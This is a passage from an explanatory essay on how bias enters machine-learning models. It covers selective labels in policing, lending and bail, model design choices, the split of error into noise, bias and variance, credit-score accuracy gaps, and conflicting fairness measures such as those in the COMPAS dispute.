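The proof of bias reversal assumes that the model receives each person's group as an input, which the law may forbid. If the other inputs reveal the group perfectly, the reversal still happens without the group column. Strong proxies for gender contributed to the models' discrimination against women in the admissions experiment, but proxies for race could make a model trained on the results of police searches more lenient toward Black pedestrians, because those records make the disliked group look less risky.

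If the inputs only partly reveal a person's group, the direction of the effect can change. Suppose the only input is neighborhood, and nearly all white people live in one neighborhood and nearly all Black people in another. Prejudiced police might search additional Black people mainly in the white neighborhood. Those searches will turn up little, so the predicted risk for that neighborhood will fall, and most of the people who benefit will be white. A developer therefore can't predict the effect from the officers' prejudice alone.

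### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City program under which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. The records cover 2008 to 2013 and include more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. The economists used only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, and split these searches at random into two sets.

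They trained a model on the first set to predict contraband from all the available information, including the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They then used its predictions on the second set to decide which searches a simulated officer would have made, with a lower threshold for searching Black people, and deleted the results of the other searches. The simulated officer always searched half of the people, but the economists varied the thresholds so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of those searched.

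They then trained the three kinds of model from the table, hiding the stated reason from each, and counted the Black people in the top half of predicted risk. As the simulated officer grew more prejudiced, that number fell under the model trained on search results, but rose under the model that predicted searches and the one that counted unsearched people as clean. All three results matched the theory.

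The simulation shows that the results hold with real inputs, limited data and an ordinary logistic regression. It is weaker evidence about real police, because the simulated officer followed the rule the theory assumes.

### Why inconsistent decisions can help

In Rambachan and Roth's police example, the officer's private information is useful. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, instead assumes that whatever affects a recruiter's choices but never reaches the data is noise, such as the weather or a sports result. Random choices of this kind can act as accidental experiments.

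Cowgill's recruiter can interview only one of two types of candidate and is biased toward the weaker type. On some days noise outweighs the bias, and the recruiter picks the stronger type. The records show a 1 for everyone who passes the interview and a 0 for everyone else, including people who were never interviewed. This is like counting unsearched people as clean, and it makes the records understate the stronger type's ability.

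For example, suppose that 60% of the stronger type would pass the interview and 20% of the weaker type would. The model always picks the type with more recorded passes:

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Recorded passes, stronger type | Recorded passes, weaker type | Model's choice | Pass rate with recruiter | Pass rate with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | Weaker | 20% | 20% |
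| 20% of the time | 12% | 16% | Weaker | 28% | 20% |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 14% | Stronger | 32% | 60% |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the model has nothing to learn from and copies the bias. A little noise in the recruiter's choices makes the result worse, because the model removes the few good choices that the recruiter made by accident. When noise exceeds 25%, the stronger type's better results become visible in the records, and the model does much better than the recruiter. The larger the true difference between the types, the less noise this takes. Even then, the model's recorded rates of 18% and 14% greatly understate the real ratio of three to one. The records would show the correct ratio only if the recruiter chose at random.

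Cowgill also warns developers who choose projects by how well a model fits past data. The fit is best when the recruiter was consistent, which is also when the model will copy the bias most closely.

He tested a model of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would receive an offer. During the experiment, the algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and gave around 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, while human screeners handled the rest as usual. The interviewers did not know whether the algorithm or a screener had selected each candidate.

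Candidates whom the algorithm picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass than candidates both would have picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without elite degrees or referrals. This is good evidence that a model trained on biased human choices can be less biased than the people who made them. The evidence that noise was the reason is weaker, because the draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text.

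Rambachan and Roth prove that bias reversal still occurs when the officer's estimates contain random errors, under some conditions on how the errors are distributed. The two theories make different assumptions about what the decision-maker knows. Before relying on either, a developer would need to find out whether the unrecorded reasons for past decisions were related to the outcome.

### If the outcomes are wrong too

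Bias reversal requires that the outcomes recorded for the people selected be correct. Rambachan and Roth mention that police might plant evidence on Black people or ignore evidence against white people. In the search example, if officers ignored half of the contraband they found on A, the model trained on search results would predict 15% for A and 20% for B, and the reversal would disappear. The lender's original records have the same kind of fault, since they list half of B's repaid loans as defaults.

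Cowgill's argument is also vulnerable to bias in the interview results. If interviewers unfairly fail more than two-thirds of the stronger candidates who should pass, the weaker type will have more recorded passes even if the recruiter chooses at random. No amount of noise in the selection can then correct the model. Both results therefore support Zoldi's claim that biased data need not produce a biased model, but only if selection is the main fault in the data.

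Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their conclusions may also change if the decision-maker's prejudice comes from relying on stereotypes or from judging one group less accurately than another.

A model can also disadvantage people who were helped for reasons missing from its data. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) considers models used to prioritize people for scarce help. A caseworker may give someone priority because of a conversation that nobody logged, and the paper says that models trained on such records systematically give these people too little priority. It proposes training the model to perform well under a range of assumptions about how much the missing information mattered.

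### Fair among past borrowers, unfair among applicants

Selective labels, which record outcomes only for people selected by past decisions, can make a fairness correction fail even if the model's predictions are correct. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) assume that past decisions depended only on recorded information. Under this assumption, a model can learn the right probabilities, but a fairness measure calculated on the selected people may be wrong for everyone else.

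For example, suppose the lender's loan officer again approved everyone in A and only applicants with strong files in B, but this time the data include file strength. A new model approves applicants with strong files in both groups, so it approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. This satisfies equal opportunity.

The lender can't see this, because it knows only about past borrowers. Among them, the model approves 80% of A's repayers and 100% of B's, since everyone in B who received a loan had a strong file. The model seems to favor B. The cheapest way to equalize the rates is to refuse one in five of B's strong files at random:

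| Share of people who would repay that the model approves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction, among past borrowers | 80% | 100% |
| Before the correction, among all applicants | 80% | 80% |
| After the correction, among past borrowers | 80% | 80% |
| After the correction, among all applicants | 80% | 64% |

The correction has made a fair model unfair to the same group that the loan officer disliked. Kallus and Zhou attribute this to "disparate benefit of the doubt". The officer approved weak applicants from A but refused those from B, so the B borrowers in the data were more strictly selected. Kallus and Zhou prove that if past decisions gave one group sufficiently more benefit of the doubt, a model adjusted for equal opportunity on the selected data will disadvantage the other group.

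They also used the New York stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that across the whole city it would still target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

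Kallus and Zhou's citywide estimates correct for race and police precinct, but they depend on a strong assumption that within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled those they didn't. Police presumably stop people who seem suspicious, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The underlying problem is well supported, though. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

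*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the problem to lenders that keep making decisions as their applicants change. It proves that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. Its method predicts the missing outcomes and allows for errors in those predictions. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a method with access to every true outcome.

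### Learning from lenient judges

The best way to find out how selection has affected a model is to recover the missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, came close to doing this for bail decisions in New York City, where judges released 72% of defendants before trial. Nobody knows whether the rest would have missed a court date or been arrested again if released.

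The economists estimated what share of defendants would misbehave if all of them were released. They could do this because the courts assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released at least 85% of defendants. For example, if 26% of the people released by judges with a 70% release rate misbehave, and 29% of those released by judges with an 85% rate, extending the line to a release rate of 100% suggests that 32% of all defendants would misbehave. They made similar estimates of how misconduct was related to race and to each of the model's inputs.

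Dobbie, Arnold and Hull defined discrimination as a difference in risk scores between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. By this measure, a conventional model trained on released defendants, without race as an input, scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (about 8%) higher. In an earlier study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), they also found discrimination in both a simple regression and a more sophisticated model.

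The racial gap came mainly from the model's inputs, not from selection. When Arnold and colleagues corrected for selection alone, the model's squared error fell by about 12.5%, but the gap barely changed. One of the inputs was felony convictions, which Black defendants were more likely to have than white defendants who posed the same risk. If the difference is 10 percentage points and the model adds 8 points to the score of anyone with a conviction, that input alone creates a gap of 0.8 points. Rambachan and Roth's theory concerns labels and selection, so it would not have predicted inheritance through the inputs.

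To remove the gap, the economists estimated how much each input differed by race among defendants with the same risk and subtracted that difference. The new model had no gap by their measure, and its squared error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, so biased policing is less likely to explain them. When they built the adjusted models from released defendants alone, without correcting for selection, the remaining discrimination was small and statistically insignificant, so the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou describe is possible but not inevitable.

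Because no judge released everyone, the method's estimates depend on extending the trend correctly. The adjustment also uses race explicitly, which may be illegal in the United States, though the conventional model may be illegal too. Many institutions also have no equivalent of randomly assigned judges. A lender could make the method easier to apply by assigning applications to loan officers at random, provided that some of them approve nearly everyone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much can be learned about the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy when outcomes are observed only for selected people.

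## Separating the model's share of the bias from the data's share

A model can treat a group unfairly even when every record is correct and nobody is missing. Suppose the lender has fixed its records and finds that group B's weak files, unlike group A's, are mostly short rather than bad. Of the people with weak files, 60% repay in group B, compared with 20% in group A. The lender leaves out the group column, so the model's only input is whether a file is strong or weak.

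Of the 2,000 people with weak files, 600 repaid: 300 of the 1,500 in A and 300 of the 500 in B. The model therefore predicts a 30% chance of repayment for everyone with a weak file and refuses them all. It approves 80% of the people in A who would repay, but only 57% of those in B (400 of 700).

### How a model adds bias

*Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, separates faults in the data from a badly chosen model or loss function (the formula that measures error during training). The lender chose both the model and the loss function badly. Its model fits one rule to two groups that need different ones. Training minimizes the average error over everybody, so the rule mostly suits A, which has three-quarters of the weak files. The prediction of 30% is much closer to A's true rate than to B's.

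The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that maximizing average accuracy is a choice that favors the majority. One of her examples is k-means, a common method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the cluster centers to keep the total distance between points and their centers small. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group far away, k-means with two clusters puts both centers inside the large group and treats the small one as outliers. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective but not the data, each group got its own cluster.

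Developers often add a penalty for complexity, called regularization, to stop a model from learning chance patterns in its training data. The penalty can also stop it from learning real patterns that matter only to a small group. Suppose the lender lets its model learn separate rates for A's and B's weak files. The average squared error (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) would fall by 0.015. If the penalty for the extra rate is larger than that, the model will keep the single rate. If B had a tenth as many people, the error would fall by only 0.0025, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to stop the model from learning B's separate rate.

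Compression can do similar damage after training. Developers can make a neural network smaller and faster by pruning it (deleting connections that seem to matter little) or by storing its numbers less precisely. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of examples. Pruning did the most harm to underrepresented features. A connection that helps with only a few examples has little effect on average accuracy, so it looks dispensable.

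A model may also lack the inputs it needs for one group. Even if the lender trains a model just for B, nothing in the data distinguishes the 300 people with weak files who would repay from the 200 who would not. Sometimes the inputs exist but the model makes little use of them. When the UK canceled its A-level exams in 2020, officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had given. If no student at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one for anybody there. Grades tended to fall at state schools in poor neighborhoods and rise at private schools. Stinson points out that the records of past results were complete. The fault was in the model, which tied students' grades to their school's past results regardless of their own record.

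### Is bias "a data problem"?

On June 20, 2020, according to Synced (2020), AI researchers began arguing on Twitter about PULSE, a system that a Duke University team had built to turn blurry photographs into sharp ones. It had turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reproduces much of the exchange.

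LeCun's Senegal example is convincing about which people PULSE would get wrong, since either version would fail the group that was rare in its data. But how badly it fails them depends partly on the design. PULSE searches the faces an image generator can produce for one that matches the blurry picture when shrunk. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same generator but started the search from different random points, and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama, including nonwhite ones.

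Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, blamed the objective. He wrote that a system trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimized squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimized absolute error. The objective does matter, but his example seems backwards, at least in the simplest case. Suppose a model must give everyone the same answer, and the right answer is 1 for 75% of people and 0 for the rest. The answer that minimizes squared error is the mean, 0.75, while the answer that minimizes absolute error is the median, 1, which ignores the minority.

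LeCun then said he had not meant that data were the only cause, and that bias could also come from the input features, the model's architecture, the objective, and how people deploy the system. But he still thought data were the primary source of bias in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features from raw inputs instead of using features people designed. He argued that choosing a neural network over logistic regression will not make a system intrinsically biased toward certain people. This is true before training, but once training starts, a model too simple to learn a separate pattern for each of two groups will usually learn the majority group's pattern.

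His preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. One critic, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this is also an algorithmic choice.

Sara Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) criticized the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Her argument is partly practical, since rebalancing the data requires developers to know in advance which features cause the bias and to have complete labels for protected attributes and their proxies. Changing the model's design may be less work. Hooker gives training length and differential privacy as examples of design choices that can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, so accuracy falls most on patterns that appear in only a few records.

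The participants were talking about different things:

| | What the claim is about | Where bias comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A general learning method, such as a neural network that takes in raw pixels | Mostly the data |
| Gebru | The whole system and the society around it | Data, design and society |
| Hooker | The choices developers make when they design and train a model | Design as well as data |
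| Stinson | A set of rules for a particular task | Any stage, including the rules |

Stinson defends her meaning with a case that involves no training data. School boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Students whose last names began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited two extra weeks for classes to start. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but here it delayed schooling mainly for one ethnic group. Correcting the data could not have removed this bias, because the names were accurate and the bias came from sorting by them.

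Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. LeCun can call a neural network unbiased before training, and Gebru can call a system built from it biased in use, without contradicting each other. Once LeCun had listed his five causes, they also agreed that data were not the only one. Gebru also made a broader point, which dividing the blame between data and model leaves out. In a tutorial that month, quoted by VentureBeat, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math."

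The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing takes responsibility away from the people who design algorithms. Stinson treats responsibility as a separate question, since locating a bias does not show who should have prevented it. How much bias comes from the design in practice still has to be measured.

### When the model's gap is larger than the data's

A simple test is to compare the gap between groups in the model's decisions with the gap in its training labels. If the gap in the decisions is larger, the model has amplified the bias. The lender's original records wrongly listed half of B's repaid loans as defaults, so they showed that 50% of A and 25% of B had repaid. The model approved 50% of A and nobody in B, which widened the gap from 25 percentage points in the labels to 50 in the decisions.

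The extra 25 points came from the cutoff. The records showed a 40% repayment rate for B's strong files, so a rule that approves only people with at least a 50% chance of repaying approves none of these applicants. If the lender instead approved 40% of them at random, and approved every other kind of file at its own recorded repayment rate, the gap would stay at 25 points. That would be a strange way to lend, but it shows that the same data and predictions can lead to quite different gaps.

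Researchers have found amplification in several kinds of systems. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's results for COMPAS are a recent example. Stinson cites two studies in which recommendation systems produced results more biased than their training data. *Bias in the Machine?* cites work by Degelin and colleagues finding that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, intensifies bias beyond what imbalanced data would explain. Amplification can also build up over time if a model's decisions affect the data that developers later collect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies the feedback loops that cause this.

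The test has a serious weakness because it uses the labels as its baseline. A model that exactly reproduced the 25-point gap in the labels would show no amplification, even though the two groups actually repay equally often.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a more informative method, which also suggests what to do about each cause. They start with a difference in error between two groups and divide each group's error into three parts:

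- **Noise** is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best one, usually because the model is too simple.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because a model trained on a different sample of people would have made different predictions.

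For squared error, a group's total error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the gap between the groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula needs extra weights, because random variation sometimes turns a wrong decision into a right one.

In the lender's corrected records, the two groups' errors differ by 0.08. The table shows how the errors change when the lender changes the model, the number of records or the inputs:

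| What the lender uses | Error for A | Error for B | B minus A | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.165 | 0.245 | 0.080 | Half bias, half noise |
| A separate model for each group | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.040 | Noise |
| Separate models, but only 20 records from B | 0.160 | 0.220 | 0.060 | Noise and variance |
| Separate models, with rent payments for B's weak files | 0.160 | 0.155 | −0.005 | Almost no gap |

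Separate models remove half of the original gap without any new data, so that half is the model's share. The other half is noise, because repayment is harder to predict when its probability is 60% than when it is 20%, and no model can do better with file strength alone. The last row assumes that the lender obtains rent records, and that half of the people in B with weak files pay their rent on time. Of those who do, 90% repay their loans, compared with 30% of those who don't. The rent records make repayment slightly easier to predict in B than in A.

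Each part therefore has its own remedy. If the gap comes from bias, the developer should try a more flexible model. If it comes from variance, more records will help, particularly from the group that has few. If it comes from noise, the developer needs better inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that when the noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across the groups unless it is given more information or predicts less accurately than it could. They object to the second option in fields such as medicine, where deliberately worse predictions can harm patients.

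Variance, noise and bias are harder to measure than to define. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on many random samples of the records. Noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many inputs, because few people have exactly the same values for all of them. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when a developer compares two models on the same data. The developer can therefore tell whether another model would narrow the gap without separating noise from bias.

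To predict how far error would fall with more data, Chen and colleagues train the model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error. The curve has the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, for example, collecting four times as many records halves the first term but doesn't affect δ.

They tried this on the Adult census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between women's and men's error rates by 40%. They estimated that the gap would still be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. This is compatible with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that deleting 80% of a group's records usually does little harm, since additional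 records help most when a developer has few.

The remaining gap was concentrated in one occupation. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-income women but only 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing "managerial" into narrower categories might help.

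"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" also describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was not most accurate for them, so group size alone does not explain accuracy. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests where to look for better inputs. In a third test, on book reviews, the squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. The paper estimates that adding reviews of more books by the less represented gender might eliminate that gap.

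More flexible models can make less accurate predictions. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group increased errors for both groups because each model was trained on data from fewer people.

Chen and colleagues exclude label bias from their analysis, so their split is useful only after a developer has good reason to trust the labels. The labels in the lender's original records are incorrect, and a model that uses the group column predicts them about as well as any model could. Its squared error is 0.160 for A and 0.165 for B, so the method would find almost no gap to explain, although the model refuses everyone in B. Adding inputs can even make things worse if the label does not measure the outcome that matters, a danger Stanford HAI describes in an article on risk models with too many inputs.

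### American credit scores

The best evidence on how much of the bias in consumer lending comes from the model and how much from the data is in Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). They combined credit reports on 50 million Americans with property records and marketing data, and studied VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of the FICO score. To test how well it predicted default among rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether those applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans.

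The score was less accurate for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, so a lower AUC does not show that the scores were too low on average. An inaccurate score can be either too high or too low.

Blattner and Nelson then tested how much of the bias came from the model. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 items from their credit reports, and got similar accuracy and similar gaps. They also tried training a separate model for each group, in case one rule did not suit both, and reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally, in case the majority was dominating the training. Neither change made much difference, whether they used a simple logistic regression or more advanced methods.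 The separate models relied on similar inputs in similar ways, so a single rule seems to have suited both groups.

Most of the gap therefore came from the data. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have such thin files. The score was also less accurate for people with past defaults or only one type of loan, both of which were more common among disadvantaged applicants. These differences in files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

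Thin files thus explain only part of the gap, though the paper's summary emphasizes them. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which often do not appear on ordinary credit reports, did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to foresee, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. They also inferred race from names and addresses, and call their calculation of the shares a rough approximation.

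These results weaken the argument that a lender can choose a fairer model from many equally accurate ones. All the models ranked disadvantaged applicants less accurately, so choosing a different model did little to reduce this kind of unfairness. The choice may still matter for other kinds, such as gaps in approval rates, which differed noticeably between Alcarva's models.

Blattner and Nelson built an economic model of mortgage lending and estimated that making scores equally precise for every group would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who were already worth lending to. But thin credit files are partly the result of past refusals. People who cannot get a loan do not build a repayment record, so their next score is also less accurate.

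## Measuring whether a model treats groups unequally

Blattner and Nelson compared how accurately a credit score ranked applicants within different groups. A model can also approve one group less often, refuse a larger share of its members who would have repaid, or give them the same scores as people in other groups who have a different risk of default. The same model often looks fair by one of these measures and unfair by another, and most of the measures depend on labels that may be wrong.

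### The main measures

Each measure compares a rate in group A with the same rate in group B. In the formulas, Y is the true outcome (1 if the person would repay, 0 if not), D is the lender's decision (1 for approval), S is the model's score and G is the group. For example, P(D = 1 | G = B) is the share of group B that the lender approves.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The adverse impact ratio, another name for the disparate-impact ratio, is B's approval rate divided by A's.
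- **Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. This rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), is the true positive rate (TPR).
- **Equalized odds** requires equal TPRs and also equal approval rates among people who would default. The second rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the false positive rate (FPR).
- **Calibration** requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s. The version for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved people to repay. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV).

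Demographic parity is measured without outcomes, so wrong labels cannot distort it. It makes most sense when the labels are unreliable or when there is good reason to think the groups are equally qualified. But it doesn't measure which applicants within each group get the loans. If the lender approved A's strong files and B's weak ones, it would approve half of each group, and 80% of its borrowers in B would default.

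Equal opportunity suits decisions in which the worst mistake is to refuse someone who qualifies, such as denying treatment to a sick patient. It doesn't count approvals of people who don't qualify, so a lender could satisfy it while making far more unaffordable loans to one group. Equalized odds covers both mistakes and is the better choice when both do serious harm. In bail decisions, for example, a court may jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one.

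Calibration matters most when people use the score itself, as when a bank sets an interest rate or a judge reads a risk estimate. Without it, a judge would have to interpret the same number differently for each group. But a calibrated score can still be very unfair. Suppose the lender has correct records and scores people in A at 80% or 20%, depending on file strength, but scores everyone in B at 50%. These scores are calibrated, because half of B does repay. If the lender approves only people who score at least 60%, it refuses everyone in B, including the 400 people with strong files who would repay.

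### Why the measures conflict

A model usually cannot satisfy all of these measures when the groups have different base rates. To see why, take a group of N people, of whom a share p would repay. The lender approves TPR × pN of these good borrowers. For each one, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will default. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by all (1 − p)N defaulters in the group gives

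FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV and TPR both at 80%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 250 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 200 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 50 |
| Share of group approved | 50% | 25% |
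| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 750 (6.7%) |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds and demographic parity. The lender could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by approving 100 more people who will default. But then only 57% of its borrowers in that group would repay, compared with 80% in the first.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, the model never approves anyone who will default, or it approves nobody. Better predictions also narrow the gap in false positive rates. With PPV and TPR at 95%, the rates are 5% and 1.7%, so the gap falls from 13 percentage points to about 3. A lender that cites the formula to excuse a large gap should therefore show that it could not have predicted better.

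### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous because of COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Here a positive prediction is unfavorable, since it labels the defendant high-risk. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants with no recorded reoffense, COMPAS had labeled 23% of white defendants and a much larger share of Black defendants high-risk. Among those who had reoffended, 48% of white defendants and a smaller share of Black defendants had not been labeled high-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

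Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, and other critics replied that these were the wrong measures. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity and calibration, and its AUC was about 0.69 for both races. According to Fogliato and colleagues, a series of papers then showed that no tool could satisfy both sides' measures when recorded reoffending rates differed between groups, as they did in ProPublica's data.

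Both sides had calculated correctly. Northpointe's measures help a judge interpret a score. ProPublica's describe the risk that a defendant who will not reoffend is labeled high-risk, which can happen even when the score is calibrated. The proof shows that the two sides' demands conflict, but people still have to decide which mistakes matter more.

Both sides of the dispute used arrests as a substitute for crimes, so the reoffending rates they measured may not match the true ones. Fogliato and colleagues' earlier calculation showed that if the true rates were equal across racial groups, the gaps in COMPAS's errors would probably be larger. This weakens the view, held by some readers, that the racial gap in false positives was a harmless result of different reoffending rates.

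### Auditing a model with wrong labels

The lender's original records, which list half of B's repaid loans as defaults, show how wrong test labels can mislead an auditor. The table compares two rules, first by the true outcomes and then by the recorded labels:

| Rule and labels | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | PPV, A and B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all strong files, true outcomes | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 80% |
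| Approve all strong files, recorded labels | 80% and 80% | 20% and 40% | 80% and 40% | 76.25% |
| Refuse all of B, true outcomes | 80% and 0% | 20% and 0% | 80% and none approved | 72.5% |
| Refuse all of B, recorded labels | 80% and 0% | 20% and 0% | 80% and none approved | 78.75% |

The first rule is fair by every measure when the auditor uses the true outcomes. In the recorded labels, however, only 40% of approved borrowers in B appear to repay, so the rule seems to lend recklessly to B. An auditor using these labels who insisted on predictive parity would tell the lender to be stricter with B, and one who looked only at accuracy would prefer the rule that refuses everyone in B.

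Equal opportunity gives the right answer in both cases, partly by luck. The wrong labels affect the same share of B's repayers with strong files as of those with weak ones, so the people still recorded as repayers are typical of all repayers. Suppose instead that an auditor knows that 250 of B's recorded defaulters repaid, but not which ones. If the first rule had approved all 250, B's true TPR would be 90% and its FPR 10%. If it had refused them all, the TPR would be 40% and the FPR 60%. So an auditor who knows exactly how many labels are wrong may still be unable to tell whether the rule is generous or harsh to B.

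Fogliato and colleagues derived general limits of this kind for cases where some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. To simplify the main calculations, they assume that arrest records for Black defendants are correct and that there were no false arrests, though their method also works without the first assumption.

Very few people who reoffended without being arrested might be enough to overturn an audit of COMPAS. COMPAS passes an ordinary calibration test on arrests. If 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, it could fail the test for actual reoffending, and if 7% had, it might fail no matter which defendants they were. On a different test, 20 unrecorded reoffenders would be enough to overturn the result if they all scored 8 on COMPAS's ten-point scale, or 30 if the number who could share a score were limited.

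The results for accuracy are even less certain. If 5% of white defendants had reoffended without arrest, the tool's true AUC for white defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76. If 12% had, it could be between 0.51 and 0.84, which is from barely better than guessing to quite good.

Wrong labels can also make a fair tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The records listed 13,552 of the 31,607 white offenders as having reoffended. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, the score could have been calibrated. Those 1,001 would have been only 6.9% of all the white offenders who reoffended. Adjusting the score to match the arrest data might then have introduced a bias.

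Many of these figures describe the worst case, in which the unrecorded offenders have the scores that would most undermine the audit. They show that the audits are fragile, but the audits' conclusions may still be right. An auditor can narrow the ranges by assuming more about who escapes arrest, but then the result depends on that assumption. Fawkes and colleagues, who later wrote software that reproduces these limits and handles other kinds of data bias, warn that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security".

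### Tests that need no true outcome

To avoid the problem of wrong labels, a tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the details that suggest the applicant's group, such as a name. Any difference in the decisions must then come from those details. The study with altered admissions scores used a version of this test, with each application rewritten to read as a man's and as a woman's.

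The lender's original model, which uses group membership as an input, would fail the test. Of the 1,000 applicants in B, the 500 with strong files would go from refusal to approval if the tester changed their group to A.

When people make the decisions, some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose a tester sends a bank 100 pairs. The bank treats both versions alike in 85 pairs, approves only the A version in 12, and approves only the B version in 3. If the group made no difference, each of the 15 split pairs would be equally likely to favor either version. The chance that 12 or more would favor A is then less than 2%, so the bank probably discriminates.

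A model can pass the paired test and still be unfair. The earlier lender with correct records had such a model. It used only file strength, although 60% of people in B with weak files would repay. Changing the group on an application would not change the model's decision, yet the model approved 80% of the good borrowers in A and only 57% in B. The tester also has to decide what to change. A model may use the address, the school or the work history as a proxy for the group, and changing only the name leaves these in place. But changing them all may also change the applicant's real qualifications.

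### Small groups and overlapping groups

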